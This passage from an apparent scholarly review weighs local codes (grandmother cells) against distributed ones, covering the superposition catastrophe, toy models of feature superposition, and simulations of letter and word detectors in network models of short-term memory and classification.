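The other argument for local codes concerns representing several things at the same time. Suppose a dense code represents the dog as 1100, the key as 0011, the cat as 1010 and the cup as 0101. Activating the dog and the key together gives 1111, but so does activating the cat and the cup, so the blend doesn't show which pair produced it. Graded activations don't help, because each unit receives one contribution in both cases. Christoph von der Malsburg described this problem in 1986, and it became known as the superposition catastrophe. A local code with one unit each for the dog, cat, cup and key, in that order, avoids the ambiguity because the dog and the key give 1001, while the cat and the cup give 0110.

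In the sparse distributed code from the same table, the dog is 1000, the cat 1100 and the cup 0100, so a dog and a cup together produce the same pattern as a cat. Sparseness alone doesn't solve the problem in a tiny network, but it helps a great deal in a larger one. Suppose a network has 100 units and each item activates a random five. Two items without shared units activate ten units between them. The chance that all five units of some other item lie among those ten is about 1 in 299,000, so even with 1,000 stored items, a blend of two would rarely contain the full pattern of a third. With five items at once and 25 active units, the chance rises to about 1 in 1,400, and each blend would contain, on average, the patterns of 0.7 items that weren't present. Real items resemble one another, which would make such false matches more common.

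The superposition catastrophe is therefore more about short-term memory than about recognising one thing at a time. Bowers (2000), in *Further arguments in support of localist coding in connectionist networks*, wrote that only models with local codes could "currently" represent several things at once or keep track of their order. He was right to qualify the claim, because Matthew Botvinick and David Plaut published a PDP network in 2006 that recalled lists of letters. Simulations are needed to determine whether such networks use distributed codes, and Bowers's group found that some of them had learned local ones.

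Bowers and colleagues use the argument to explain why neurons in the cortex are so selective. The cortex supports short-term memory, so it may need codes that can still be told apart when they are active together. The researchers reject the idea that one set of codes generalises while another holds several items, because people do both at once. For example, someone can read three invented words, such as BLAP, DRAM and SAMP, and then repeat them. This is a reasonable objection to a strict division between the two, but BLAP has no word unit before anyone has read it, so any local units that hold it in memory must stand for its parts.

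A local code prevents the superposition catastrophe only for the things its units stand for. If a network has local units for red, blue, triangle and square, a red triangle and a blue square together activate all four units, and so do a blue triangle and a red square. The code is local for colours and shapes but distributed for coloured shapes, so the active units don't show which pair is present. The network needs either units for combinations or some other signal to show which features belong together, such as units firing at the same moment.

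### Does a slice of toast have a unit?

Plaut and McClelland think the hardest question for local theories is what counts as one thing. They contrast one's grandmother, an easy case, with the slice of toast that Jeffrey Bowers may have eaten for breakfast on 28 February 2009. He had never seen that slice before, so he can't have recognised it with a unit dedicated to it. A local theory therefore needs units for classes of things, such as toast in general.

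Plaut and McClelland argue that wherever a theorist stops adding units for finer categories, some distinction that matters in some context will be missing. Toast, for example, varies in its bread, toasting, slicing and topping. A single unit for all toast doesn't distinguish buttered toast from dry, and a unit for buttered toast still doesn't distinguish kinds of bread. A theorist could instead give every remembered slice its own unit and let all of these units contribute to recognising the next slice. Plaut and McClelland reply that the knowledge would then be spread over the connections of many units, so the theory would no longer be local. In a distributed code, two slices can have patterns that overlap more or less, and experience can adjust the overlap.

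In a 2010 reply to Plaut and McClelland, Bowers repeated his 2009 point that the theory covers only familiar items, so it doesn't apply to an individual slice of toast. But this leaves open whether buttered toast is a separate familiar item for someone who eats it every morning.

A local theory could have one unit for toast and another for butter, and buttered toast would activate both. Plaut and McClelland's objection that a single unit leaves out important distinctions would then be much weaker, because other units would supply them. But the code for buttered toast would be distributed. A theory that gives every familiar thing its own unit would need a list of familiar things, which nobody has produced. Words come closest to providing such a list, because spelling settles where one word ends and another begins.

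The same problem arises in research on artificial networks. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026) gives the example of a unit that responds to both cats and dogs, which stands for one thing at the level of mammals but more than one at the level of species. The study compares how selective different groups of units are as networks grow, which doesn't require a general answer to what counts as one thing. Gale and colleagues didn't need such an answer either, because they knew the categories before they looked at any unit. The "one thing" problem is an objection to a complete local theory of the mind, but only a weak objection to the discovery of a particular local unit.

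### When a feature should get its own unit

More recent theory concerns when a network that does its job as well as possible would give a feature a dedicated unit. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber (1998) gave an early answer in *Feature extraction through LOCOCODE*. They trained networks to reproduce their inputs while keeping the networks simple, meaning that few bits of information would be enough to specify their weights. They did not specify what kind of code the networks should use. Local codes tended to appear when each input had a single characteristic feature, and sparse codes appeared when each input was a mixture of a few features.

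In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) studied networks with more features than hidden units. Such a network can store the extra features by giving them overlapping directions, which is called feature superposition. This differs from the superposition catastrophe, although it carries a similar risk. Each input was a list of features, most of them zero, which the network had to pass through a small hidden layer and then reconstruct. The experimenters varied the features' sparsity (how rarely they were present) and importance (how heavily an error on each one counted).

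The simplest case has two features and one hidden unit. The network can store one feature accurately and ignore the other, or it can store both by using positive activation for the first and negative activation for the second. The output units turn negative values into zero, so the network recovers each feature correctly when it is present alone. If both are present, they cancel wholly or partly, and the network loses information about them. If each feature is present in 10 per cent of inputs, independently of the other, ignoring one causes errors in 10 per cent of inputs, while sharing the unit causes errors in only 1 per cent. Sharing is therefore better when features are rare. When features are common, they interfere too often, and it is better to reserve the unit for the more important one. Elhage and colleagues found that the best solution switches abruptly between these arrangements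 as sparsity and importance vary.

When a network has several hidden units, a feature can have its own dimension without having its own unit. In the first of these models, the hidden units simply pass on their weighted sums, so one could rotate the hidden code to make every unit respond to a different mixture of features, and adjust the weights to keep the output the same. When Elhage and colleagues also made the hidden units turn negative values into zero, the code could no longer be rotated freely, and many units came to represent a single feature each. In their networks with ten features and five hidden units, the units went from representing one feature to representing several as the features became rarer, and some networks contained both kinds of unit. In a larger model, which computed the absolute values of 100 features with 40 hidden units, the units that represented one feature tended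 to represent the most important features.

This makes grandmother cells a doubtful prediction. One's grandmother may be important, but she is absent from nearly everything one sees, and rare things can share units with the least interference. A grandmother cell would be more likely in a network with units to spare. Elhage and colleagues caution that it is very unclear how much of this carries over to real networks. Their ten-feature model also had an artificial weakness, in that, whenever possible, it bypassed the function meant to make its hidden units special.

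Their results also suggest that a unit's strongest activations are not enough to show that it is local. Many units in the larger model had a primary feature with a large weight and others with small weights. The strongest activations of such a unit would all come from its primary feature, so a researcher who looked only at those would mistake the unit for a local one.

Units can respond to several things for reasons other than a lack of capacity. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, notes that polysemantic units, which respond to several unrelated things, also arise in networks with spare capacity. It distinguishes them from neurons with mixed selectivity, which respond to combinations of task variables. Responding to combinations makes some decisions easier. Suppose an animal should respond to a light or a tone, but not to both together. No weighted sum of a light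 unit and a tone unit gives the right answer in every case. If a third unit is active only when both are present, the network can add the first two units' activities and subtract twice the third's. The third unit mixes light and tone, but it is also a local unit for "light with tone".

Other theorists start from two constraints on real neurons, which cannot fire at a negative rate and which use energy when they fire. In *Disentanglement with Biological Constraints*, Whittington, Dorrell and colleagues (2022) proved that in a simple network these constraints favour units that each follow a single factor. Suppose an object's size and brightness vary independently between −1 and 1. A unit that follows size alone needs a constant of 1 added to keep its activation from going negative. A unit that computes 0.8 × size − 0.6 × brightness can fall to −1.4, when the object is small and bright, so it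 needs a constant of 1.4. Energy in the model is the square of activation, so the constant adds 1.96 to the mixed unit's energy use and 1 to the size-only unit's. The varying part uses the same energy in both, because 0.8<sup>2</sup> + 0.6<sup>2</sup> = 1.

They proved a second theorem for networks that receive only mixtures of the factors. The current version of the paper corrects the published one, which left out some necessary assumptions, including that the code must be a linear function of the factors. In their simulations, training produced pure units only when the network had to keep its activations non-negative and both its activity and its weights small. A penalty that made the code sparse did not have this effect. The theory also allows spare copies of a unit, since four units, each with half the activation and half the outgoing weights, use exactly as much energy as one.

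Dorrell, Hsu and colleagues (2024), in *Range, not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations*, worked out exactly when pure units are best in this kind of network. The factors need not be independent. In the simplest case, where they are uncorrelated, a mixed unit is cheaper if

b<sup>2</sup> < b<sub>1</sub><sup>2</sup> + b<sub>2</sub><sup>2</sup>,

where b is the constant that the mixed unit needs and b<sub>1</sub> and b<sub>2</sub> are the constants for two pure units that would replace it. With size and brightness again, two pure units need constants of 1 each, which cost 2 in total. A unit that adds size and brightness needs a constant of 2 if some objects are both as small and as dark as possible, and this costs 4. If there are no such objects, and the sum never falls below −1, the mixed unit needs a constant of only 1 and is the cheaper choice. The decisive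 cases are therefore the extreme ones. In one of their datasets, removing a single data point was enough to change the best code from pure to mixed.

They found the same tendency in more complicated networks. Leaving extreme combinations out of the training data mixed the units far more than adding correlations while keeping the full range. Grid cells track an animal's position in space, and rewards distort their firing pattern in some experiments but not in others. Under the theory, this difference depends on whether place and reward varied independently over their full ranges.

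Size and brightness are properties of things, whereas a person or a word is a thing. A unit that tracks size is a local code for size but only part of a distributed code for objects, much like an edge detector. These theorems explain why a single unit might have a clear meaning, which many people used to think unlikely, but they don't predict a unit for a particular person, such as one's grandmother.

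Theoretical results weaken Plaut and McClelland's case for caring more about the similarities between patterns than about individual units. In general, many different sets of units can produce the same similarities, because rotating a code leaves the similarities unchanged. But Dorrell, Latham and Whittington (2026), in *Convex Efficient Coding*, proved that if activations cannot be negative and the units' responses are different enough from one another, every optimal code contains the same responses. In such cases, a model that reproduces the similarities of an optimal code has to reproduce the individual units too. They also extended the earlier theory to factors whose effects on the input overlap. The pressure to keep weights small can then make the best code mix factors that it would otherwise separate, or the reverse.

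### What behaviour can decide

Psychologists usually judge a model by whether it behaves as people do. Distributed models of reading, memory and language have done well by this standard, and Plaut and McClelland take this as a sign that the models' principles are right. But a successful network model isn't automatically evidence for distributed codes. Page (2000), in *Connectionist modelling in psychology*, proposed a general local model with many of the properties of fully distributed ones. Bowers (2002), in *Challenging the widespread assumption that connectionism and distributed representations go hand-in-hand*, objected to treating connectionism and distributed representations as inseparable.

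Models with opposite assumptions about word units can account for the same basic abilities, and reading aloud is the clearest example. English has regular words such as MINT and irregular ones such as PINT, and people can also pronounce words they have never seen. The dual-route model handles irregular words with a local unit for each word, and new words with rules for converting letters to sounds. The distributed models of Mark Seidenberg, McClelland, Plaut and others learn a single set of connections from spelling to sound, which they use to pronounce both the words they were trained on and many invented ones.

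Bowers objects that researchers tested the distributed models only on invented words whose letters appeared in familiar positions. This does limit what those tests showed, but a local model whose letter units are tied to positions would have the same difficulty with letters in unfamiliar positions. Success on such a test depends more on how a model represents position than on whether it has word units.

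Behaviour often fails to separate the theories because it depends on a network's output, and very different hidden codes can produce the same output. In the first model of Elhage and colleagues, for example, one can replace the hidden code with a rotated one without changing the output at all. Behaviour can help identify the code only when the code affects something else observable, such as how fast the network learns, what it forgets, or how learning one item changes its response to another.

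People recognise a word more readily if they have met it recently, an effect called priming. If reading a word strengthens the connections of a single word unit, the benefit should stay with that word. In a distributed code, the strengthened connections also serve words with overlapping patterns, so one might expect the change to help or interfere with those words too. In 2000, Bowers cited recent priming data as a problem for theories that rely on distributed codes. Two years later, however, he and two colleagues concluded that distributed knowledge of spelling could apparently support long-lasting priming for one specific word. Priming of a single word is therefore not enough to show that the word has its own unit.

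## Simulations of short-term memory that learned letter detectors

Matthew Botvinick and David Plaut's *Short-term memory for serial order* (2006) describes a PDP network that repeats a list of letters in the same order, a standard test of short-term memory. The network has to hold several letters at once, so it should be vulnerable to the superposition catastrophe. If it succeeds anyway, either it can cope with ambiguous blends or its codes are not distributed.

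The network is recurrent, so its 200 hidden units receive their own previous activations along with each new input. Each letter has an input unit and an output unit. An extra input unit signals when to start recalling, and an extra output unit marks the end of the list. Letters arrive one at a time, and each changes the hidden pattern without erasing the traces of earlier letters, so by the end a single pattern has to represent the whole list. Botvinick and Plaut accepted that these blended patterns can be ambiguous. They argued that the network learns which sequences were likely in training and, when a pattern fits several lists, produces the most likely one.

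That strategy should fail for anything new. In *A fundamental limitation of the conjunctive codes learned in PDP models* (2009), Jeffrey Bowers, Markus Damian and Colin Davis represented each letter by a pattern of five active units and left one letter out of training. The network could recall lists of familiar letters, but it usually failed on the new letter, even when that was the only item. Botvinick and Plaut replied with a network that learned 999 of 1,000 possible three-letter syllables and could also recall the missing one. Neither result showed what kind of code the successful networks had learned.

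### Units for words and units for letters

In *Neural networks learn highly selective representations* (2014), Bowers, Ivan Vankov, Damian and Davis recorded from the hidden units of a similar network, which had one output unit per word. It received a list of three-letter words one at a time and then had to activate the output units for all of them together, regardless of order. They trained each network on lists of a fixed length, either one, three, five or seven words.

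*Selectivity in Neural Networks* (Martin, 2021), a doctoral thesis supervised by Bowers and Davis, describes the study in detail. The researchers counted a unit as local if its activations for one word, or for all words containing one letter, were separated from its activations for all other words by a gap of more than 0.5. With a vocabulary of 30 words, they found units for single words, including one for GUS with a gap of 0.9. Longer lists produced more of these single-word units. In the hardest condition, an average of 21 of the 30 words had their own unit.

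With 300 words, there were more words than hidden units, and letter units replaced the word units in networks trained on lists. Networks trained on single words had no letter units, those trained on lists of three had about six, and those trained on lists of five or seven had about 28. This is the best evidence that blending matters, because the number of local units rose with the number of words the network had to hold. But local units didn't guarantee accurate recall, since the networks recalled 80 per cent of the five-word lists and only 20 per cent of the seven-word lists with about the same number of letter units.

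Bowers argues that the cortex has selective neurons because short-term memory needs them. These results can support that explanation only if blending produced the codes.

### Thirty words or three hundred

In a follow-up study printed in 2016, Bowers and the same three colleagues returned to recall in order and also tested new words. They built their words from ten first consonants, ten vowels and ten final consonants, giving 1,000 possible words. (Pairs such as EA count as one letter.) The network had 30 input units, one for each letter, 200 hidden units and 30 output units, plus an input unit and an output unit for the end of the list. It was trained on either 30 or 300 of the words, presented singly or in lists of up to nine. Training on lists continued until the network recalled half of all six-word lists, roughly the rate people achieve.

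| Training | Words learned | Training trials | Recall of new words | Selective units, gap above 0.1 | Selective units, gap above 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single words | 30 | 1 million | 81% | 0 | 0 |
| Single words | 300 | 1 million | 100% | 0 | 0 |
| Lists | 30 | 3 million | very poor | 0 | 0 |
| Lists | 300 | 15 million | nearly as good as for familiar words | 33 | 14 |

The list network with 30 words failed badly on new words, but a network that learned the same 30 words one at a time got 81 per cent of new words right. Too small a vocabulary therefore can't be the whole explanation. Bowers and colleagues think that the list network handled blends by favouring familiar words, as Botvinick and Plaut had proposed, and that this bias made it worse on new ones.

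They presented all 1,000 words one at a time and drew a scatter plot for each hidden unit, using the method Berkeley's group had introduced. Each point is a word, with the unit's activation on the horizontal axis and vertical spacing added only to keep points from overlapping. In three of the four networks the points formed no interpretable pattern. In the list network with 300 words, many units had two separate bands. Unit 18 had one band near 0 and another near 1, and the upper band contained exactly the words with the letter K. The lowest activation for a K word was 0.73 above the highest for any other word. About 70 of the 100 possible K words were new to the network, so the unit had not simply memorised the training words.

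Thirty-three units had a gap above 0.1. Bowers and colleagues report that these covered 23 of the 30 letters, although their list of the units contains only 22 letters. At a threshold of 0.5, 14 letters had a unit each. When the researchers repeated all four conditions five times, selective codes again appeared only in the networks that had learned 300 words in lists, with an average of 23.8 at the lower threshold and 12.4 at the higher one.

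They conclude that this network abandoned distributed codes and succeeded by using local ones. The first claim is too strong. Every vowel on their list has a selective unit, but B, C, G, H, L, P, S and T have none. The network still recalled nearly all words containing those letters, so it must have represented those letters in some other way. A typical word also drove about 28 hidden units (14 per cent) above an activation of 0.5, but the letters of any one word have at most five detectors between them. Most of the activity therefore came from units that did not detect the word's letters.

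Bowers and colleagues point out that the same figure weakens the argument that the brain can't use local codes because too many neurons respond to each thing. In these simulations, local units existed within a fairly dense code.

### Removing the letter units

Bowers and colleagues next removed the 33 selective units one at a time and tested the damaged network on all 1,000 words, presented singly. If a unit that is active for K is needed for K, removing it should cause errors only on words with a K.

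Removing a unit barely affected words without its letter, about 99 per cent of which were still correct. For words with the letter, the failure rate averaged 25 per cent but varied widely between units. Removing unit 152, one of two units active for I, made the network fail on every word containing that letter. Removing any of eight other units had no effect.

The contrast between 25 per cent and almost zero is less impressive than it looks, because removing a unit that is already silent for words without K cannot do much harm to those words. The researchers did not report the effect of removing unselective units, which would be a better comparison.

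Spare copies could explain why removing some of the units caused no errors. Four of the eight units whose removal had no effect shared their letter with another detector. Units 152 and 155 both responded to I, for example, so unit 152 may have been enough without unit 155. But the other four were the only detectors for J, N, X and Z. Bowers and colleagues acknowledge that the network probably had a distributed code for X as well as a local unit. Theories of grandmother cells allow for spare copies, so a small effect is not evidence for or against those theories.

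In their published figures, the 14 most selective units, those with a gap of at least 0.5, caused an average failure rate of 16 per cent, while the 15 less selective units that were active for their letter caused 33 per cent. The most selective unit, unit 155 with a gap of 0.99, caused no failures. A unit's selectivity was therefore a poor guide to how much the network depended on it. Martin reads the partial losses as the graceful degradation expected of a distributed code, in which less selective units also help to represent the letter.

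The remaining four of the 33 units were "off" units, which were less active for their letter than for anything else. When the researchers removed unit 122, an off unit for O, the network recalled every word containing an O and failed on all the others. The unit seems to have been part of the code for all the other letters. Removing another off unit, for V, had almost the same effect, and removing either of the other two had very little. Bowers and colleagues decided that it was probably best not to call any of the four local. Their decision is a problem for the strict local criterion, which accepts off units and would therefore count unit 122 as local for O, the only vowel the network could recall without it.

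These experiments also do not test the proposed function of the letter units. If local codes keep several words distinct in memory, removing them should impair the recall of lists most, but Bowers and colleagues tested the damaged network only on single words.

### Did blending force the codes?

The network with letter units also had by far the longest training. It trained for 15 million trials, each a list of five words on average, for a total of about 75 million words, compared with one million for the single-word networks. Longer training alone might have produced the local codes.

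To test this, Bowers and colleagues made the single-word task harder by shrinking the hidden layer. With 100 hidden units the network needed 100,000 trials to learn 300 words, and with ten units it needed ten million. None of these networks had a unit with a gap above 0.5. This result is useful but not decisive, because the only network that trained for a comparable time had ten hidden units for 30 letters. It had too few units to have a detector for every letter, so sharing units was probably the only way it could do the task.

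The 2014 simulations come closer to a proper control. All the networks with 300 words had 200 hidden units and trained for 20 million trials, whatever the length of their lists, and those that learned single words had no letter units. Training time is therefore unlikely to explain the letter units. It may still have contributed, because the single-word networks reached perfect accuracy and then had little left to learn, while the networks with longer lists still made errors.

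Bowers and colleagues also predicted that, among four older models, only those that could recall new items would have local codes. They then rebuilt the models, which had not been designed to test this, and all four predictions were correct. The 2009 network that failed on new letters had no unit above 0.5, and neither did Botvinick and Plaut's original. Botvinick and Plaut's later network, which learned 999 syllables, had 18 such units among its 75 hidden units, and a network that learned 500 of 600 syllables had 12 among 200.

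The original model recalled lists of familiar letters without a single clearly local unit, a result that deserves more attention than it has received. Although only the related models learned local codes, Bowers (2017) writes in *Using single unit recordings in PDP and localist models* that his group had shown that the original model "and related models" solved the superposition catastrophe by learning such codes.

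Blending alone is therefore not enough to produce local codes. Bowers and colleagues agree, and argue that a large vocabulary makes the blends too ambiguous for a bias towards familiar items to resolve. This explanation fits the follow-up study, but not the 2014 study as well. The 2014 networks developed many word units after learning lists from only 30 words, whereas the later network with 30 words and even longer lists developed no local codes. Unlike the later network, the 2014 networks had an output unit for every word, which may have encouraged hidden units for words. But these output units aren't enough on their own either, because networks with the same outputs rarely developed local units when they learned single words.

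Large vocabularies also make letters more useful. A network can treat 30 words as 30 separate items, but with 300 words and 200 hidden units it benefits from breaking them into parts. The single-word network with 300 words recalled every new word, which shows that a network can learn these parts without local units. Blending and a large vocabulary together seem to have produced the local units.

Like the units for red, blue, triangle and square described earlier, letter detectors show which parts are present but not which belong together. For example, KAN and BOS would activate the same six detectors as KOS and BAN. If six words share no letters, their letters can be recombined into six words in 518,400 ways, even ignoring the order of the words in the list. The missing information could lie in finer differences between the detectors' activations, or in the 167 hidden units that were not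 selective for any letter.

Bowers and colleagues do not claim that distributed codes can never support this kind of memory. Some models store a list in their connection weights and activate one item at a time, so no blend forms. A network could also alternate rapidly between two patterns. They think these models avoid the problem instead of solving it. But a brain could avoid it too, which weakens the inference from short-term memory to local codes in the cortex.

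### Networks that learn items separately

People can hold two things in mind at once even if they have never encountered them together. The networks in the 2014 and 2016 studies were trained on several words at once, so they did not have to combine items they had learned only separately. In the conference poster *Standard feedforward neural nets cannot support cognitive superposition*, Vanegdom, Nikolaev and Garagnani tested that ability in networks without recurrent connections. Each network had 20 input, 20 hidden and 20 output units and learned to produce the right output for one input pattern at a time. The researchers then presented two inputs together and checked whether the network produced both outputs. Average accuracy over 75 trials was 36 per cent, and the networks systematically failed to produce the complete combination.

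To find out why, they trained smaller and smaller networks, down to two units per layer, and inspected the weights. They argue that backpropagation gives every weight a role in every item, so the hidden patterns interfere with each other. This agrees with the finding that networks trained on single words learn distributed codes. But a simpler explanation is the training itself. While one output pattern was correct, the units belonging only to the other had to stay off, so each input could learn to suppress the other's output. A network with a local hidden unit for each item could learn the same suppression. The experiment therefore shows a limit of training on single items, but not that local codes would overcome it.

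### An attempt to reproduce the result

Martin repeated the 2014 experiment with newer software and advice from Vankov, who had run the original simulations. The first attempt used 40 networks, five for each combination of vocabulary and list length. On the hardest lists, seven words from a vocabulary of 300, the networks recalled 29 per cent completely, slightly more than the original networks had. But no unit reached a gap of 0.5, and the highest values were 0.26 for a word and 0.17 for a letter.

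Martin then lowered the thresholds, accepting a gap of 0.1 for words and any gap for letters. Networks that had learned lists still did not have more selective units than networks that had learned single words. Units selective for letters were also more common with 30 words than with 300, the reverse of the original pattern. A second set of networks started with large random weights between −1 and 1, as the originals had. This raised the highest value to 0.47, but list length still had no effect. A third set used long short-term memory units, which have gates that control what they keep and discard. These networks recalled 98 per cent of the seven-word lists from the large vocabulary and had no units selective for words or letters.

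So a network can hold seven blended words almost perfectly without local codes, which refutes the general claim that blending forces networks to learn them. But the original result was not necessarily a mistake, because Martin could not reproduce its settings exactly. Martin's networks failed to learn the task when they used the original version of the learning procedure or the original starting activations. Vankov told Martin that the result might depend on the learning procedure and the starting weights. The original procedure used momentum, which carries part of each weight change over to the next. Momentum can't be the whole explanation, though, because the follow-up study found letter units without it.

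Martin also recorded from networks before training. With the large starting weights, one untrained unit had a gap of 0.498 for a single word, just short of the threshold that the 2014 study used for a local code. Trained and untrained networks with the same kind of starting weights had similar numbers of selective units, so some word units in small vocabularies could be accidents of the starting weights. Such accidents cannot explain the letter units in large vocabularies, because a letter unit then has to separate 30 words from 270 others, and untrained networks had almost no units that did so. The 28 letter units in the 2014 study must have come from training, though Martin could not work out why that training produced them.

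The original researchers had recorded responses only to single words, which is equivalent to recording responses to the first word of a list. Martin recorded at every position and found that only about a third of the selective units kept the same preference throughout. If the 2016 network behaved similarly, a unit such as 18 may have detected K in the first word of a list and something else, or nothing in particular, in later words.

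## Simulations of simple classifiers with known inputs

A network that handles one item at a time doesn't have to separate blended patterns, so short-term memory cannot explain any local codes it learns. Theorists already had another possible reason in mind, which is that a word's spelling is almost no guide to its meaning, so words that look alike, such as "cat" and "cot", need quite different responses. Overlapping patterns tend to have similar effects, so giving each word its own unit seems the natural way to keep the responses distinct.

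### Learning arbitrary pairs

Hinton and colleagues studied this task in 1986 because local codes seemed most helpful for it. They reasoned that if distributed codes were better even for arbitrary pairs, they would certainly be better for tasks with regularities.

They first showed that a network can need units for combinations of letters without needing one for every word. In a tiny language, "wig" and "leg" are words, while "weg", "lig" and anything ending in F are not. Units for single letters cannot separate words from non-words, because W, L, I and E each occur in one word and in one non-word that ends in G. Units for whole words would solve the problem, but so would units for the pairs WI and LE.

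For larger vocabularies they proposed hidden units that each respond to a whole set of words, such as all the words beginning with a certain letter. Each of these word-set units sends activation to every feature of meaning that occurs in any of its words. A feature becomes active only if all the active word-set units support it. The right features always pass this test. A wrong one passes only if every active set happens to contain another word with that feature, and the probability of this is

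f = [1 − (1 − p)<sup>w − 1</sup>]<sup>u</sup>,

where p is the share of words whose meaning includes the feature, w is the number of words in each set, and u is the number of word-set units that each word activates. Suppose that a feature occurs in 1 per cent of meanings, each set contains 20 words and each word activates ten units. A wrong feature then passes about once in 40 million cases, and the scheme needs only half as many hidden units as there are words. If the feature occurs in a fifth of all meanings, however, it passes wrongly 86 per cent of the time. The scheme depends on features being rare, unless training adjusts the weights to remove the errors.

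(Researchers still study codes of this general kind. *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation* (2025) examines networks trained on Boolean functions, which combine true-or-false inputs. It analyses the combinations that make up their codes, and relates a network's size to the number of features it can compute with few errors.)

Hinton and colleagues then trained a network with 30 letter units, 20 hidden units and 30 meaning units on 20 words. Each meaning unit had a one in five chance of belonging to any given word, so features were not rare. Vankov and Bowers (2017) write in *Do arbitrary input-output mappings in parallel distributed processing networks require localist coding?* that each hidden unit had strong connections to several meaning units, and that removing a hidden unit usually caused slightly more errors on several words instead of complete failure on one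 word.

The network had as many hidden units as words, so each word could have had its own unit, but the network did not learn such a code. This is good evidence that arbitrary pairs do not require local codes. But Hinton and colleagues inferred the code from the connections and the effects of damage, not from each unit's responses to all the words.

### Bands in a logic network

Berkeley's group recorded those responses in 1995, in a network that had to identify the type of a short logical argument and whether it was valid. The network received 576 arguments, such as "If A then B; A; therefore B". It had 14 input units, three output units and ten hidden value units, whose output rises and then falls as their input increases.

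Berkeley explains in *What the #$\*%! is a Subsymbol?* that when the points in a plot of hidden unit activations fell into separate bands, the researchers looked for what the arguments in each band had in common. The shared property could be an input digit that always had the same value, or two digits that were always equal or always opposite.

Hidden unit 8 had three bands of 192 arguments each. Its average activation was 0.03 for arguments with "or", 0.11 for "if ... then" and 0.82 for "not both ... and", so the activation identifies the connective. The strict local criterion counts the unit as local for "not both", which has the highest band, and as an off unit for "or", which has the lowest, if one accepts the small gap between the "or" and "if ... then" bands. It does not count the unit as local for "if ... then", because that band lies in the middle, even though the activation identifies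 that connective too.

The unit also had little to learn, because two input digits specified the connective: 01 for "or", 11 for "if ... then" and 10 for "not both". The second digit was 0 only for "not both", so a unit that responded only to this digit would have the same top band.

Berkeley says that unit 8 was not typical. Hidden unit 3 gave almost no response to 456 of the 576 arguments, and these had no definite feature in common. Its other bands depended on complicated relations between the parts of an argument. The ten units together did identify forms of argument, since every valid argument of the "If A then B; A; therefore B" type produced the same combination of bands. The network therefore used a local code for connectives and a distributed code for forms of argument.

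Berkeley took the result as a sign that such networks may be symbolic systems. *Coarse Coding in Value Unit Networks* argues that this kind of conclusion is premature because these networks do not combine their local features the way symbols are combined.

### Random patterns and photographs

The two experiments differed in so many ways that it was unclear why only one found interpretable units. Vankov and Bowers tested arbitrary mappings again, with larger networks and a fixed measure. They suspected that local codes would appear if the task was hard enough.

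In the first of their three simulations, the network learned to turn random patterns over 500 input units into random patterns over 50 output units. They varied the share of active inputs from 20 to 80 per cent, the number of pairs from 100 to 1,000 and the size of the hidden layer, and trained ten networks in each of the 36 resulting conditions. At the threshold of 0.5 that Bowers's group had used for short-term memory, none of the 360 networks contained a unit local for a single input, and lowering the threshold to 0.3 made no difference.

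Local codes may need categories, so the second simulation used 500 patterns in 50 categories of ten, with the same output for every member of a category. Vankov and Bowers varied the similarity of patterns within and between categories. Again they found no local units at 0.3 or above.

The third simulation used 400 photographs of faces, ten each of 40 people, reduced to 45 by 37 pixels. When every photograph had its own output pattern, the networks learned no local codes. When all ten photographs of a person shared an output pattern, the networks learned an average of six units that each picked out one person. Bowers shows one of these networks, in which 16 of the 500 hidden units were selective for a person at the lower threshold of 0.3. The networks with local codes needed about 23,000 training trials on average, while the networks that had to tell every photograph apart needed about 130,000.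 The networks with local codes therefore had the easier task, so difficulty can't explain this result.

Vankov and Bowers admit that they have no good explanation. The photographs had shades of grey instead of the random patterns' on-off values, but the two sets also differed in what the members of a category had in common. Ten photographs of one person share a face, and perhaps a hairstyle or a background. A useful control would divide the same photographs at random into 40 groups of ten and train the network on those. If units for groups still appeared, the cause would be the shared output; if not, it would be the resemblance between photographs of the same person.

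Vankov and Bowers found no local codes in their networks before training, even at a threshold of 0.1. But they report this check for the random patterns, for which training produced no local codes either. The check would be more informative for the photographs, because photographs of the same person resemble one another.

### Ten classes with a shared block

Gale and colleagues designed their inputs so that they knew exactly what the members of a class had in common. A shortened version with 12 digits and three classes shows the method. Each class has a block of four digits that are always 1:

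| Step | Digits |
|---|---|
| Block for class 2 | 0000 1111 0000 |
| Random digits for the other eight places | 0100 .... 0010 |
| Finished input | 0100 1111 0010 |
| Another member of class 2 | 0001 1111 1000 |
| A member of class 1 | 1111 0010 0100 |

The two members of class 2 differ in four places. The first of them differs from the member of class 1 in eight.

The real inputs had 500 digits and ten classes, so the shared block was 50 digits long. In the standard set there were 50 inputs per class, and each input had another 150 ones scattered at random over the remaining 450 places. This makes the classes less distinct than in the short example. On average, two inputs from the same class differ in 200 places, compared with about 244 for two from different classes.

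A single unit can still recognise a class by adding up the 50 digits of that class's block. A member of the class always gives a total of 50. For the 450 other inputs, about a third of those digits are 1, so the total averages 17 and the highest should be about 26. A hidden unit could learn this short-cut, but so could an output unit, so the task hardly requires a hidden layer.

The networks had one hidden layer, and each class had its own random-looking pattern over 50 output units, half of them active. Training lasted 45,000 passes through the data, by which time every network classified all its inputs correctly. Gale and colleagues then presented the training inputs again and counted the hidden units that separated one class from the other nine.

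### Measuring the gap

A denotes a unit's activations for the members of a class, and "not A" denotes its activations for everything else.

- On unit: selectivity = lowest A − highest not A, which must be positive.
- Off unit: selectivity = highest A − lowest not A, which must be negative.

In both cases the size of the number is the gap between the two groups. The formula printed in the 2018 study always takes the smaller of the two differences, which works only for on units. Suppose a unit's activations lie between 0.1 and 0.3 for the class and between 0.5 and 0.9 for everything else. The gap is 0.2, so its selectivity should be −0.2. The two differences are 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8 and 0.3 − 0.5 = −0.2, so the printed formula gives −0.8. Gale and colleagues illustrate an off unit with a selectivity of about −0.2, so they evidently measured the gap and printed the wrong formula.

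The mistake probably did not affect their counts much, but it leaves unclear whether they counted off units. They counted units with a selectivity above 0.05, and an off unit's selectivity is negative, so they may have ignored the sign or left the off units out. This matters because the off unit for O in the short-term memory network was needed for every letter except O.

The threshold matters more. A gap of 0.05 is a tenth of what Bowers's group required in 2014 and a sixth of the lowest threshold in the 2017 study. Gale and colleagues' example of an on unit had a gap of about 0.12. Vankov and Bowers would have rejected both that unit and the off unit.

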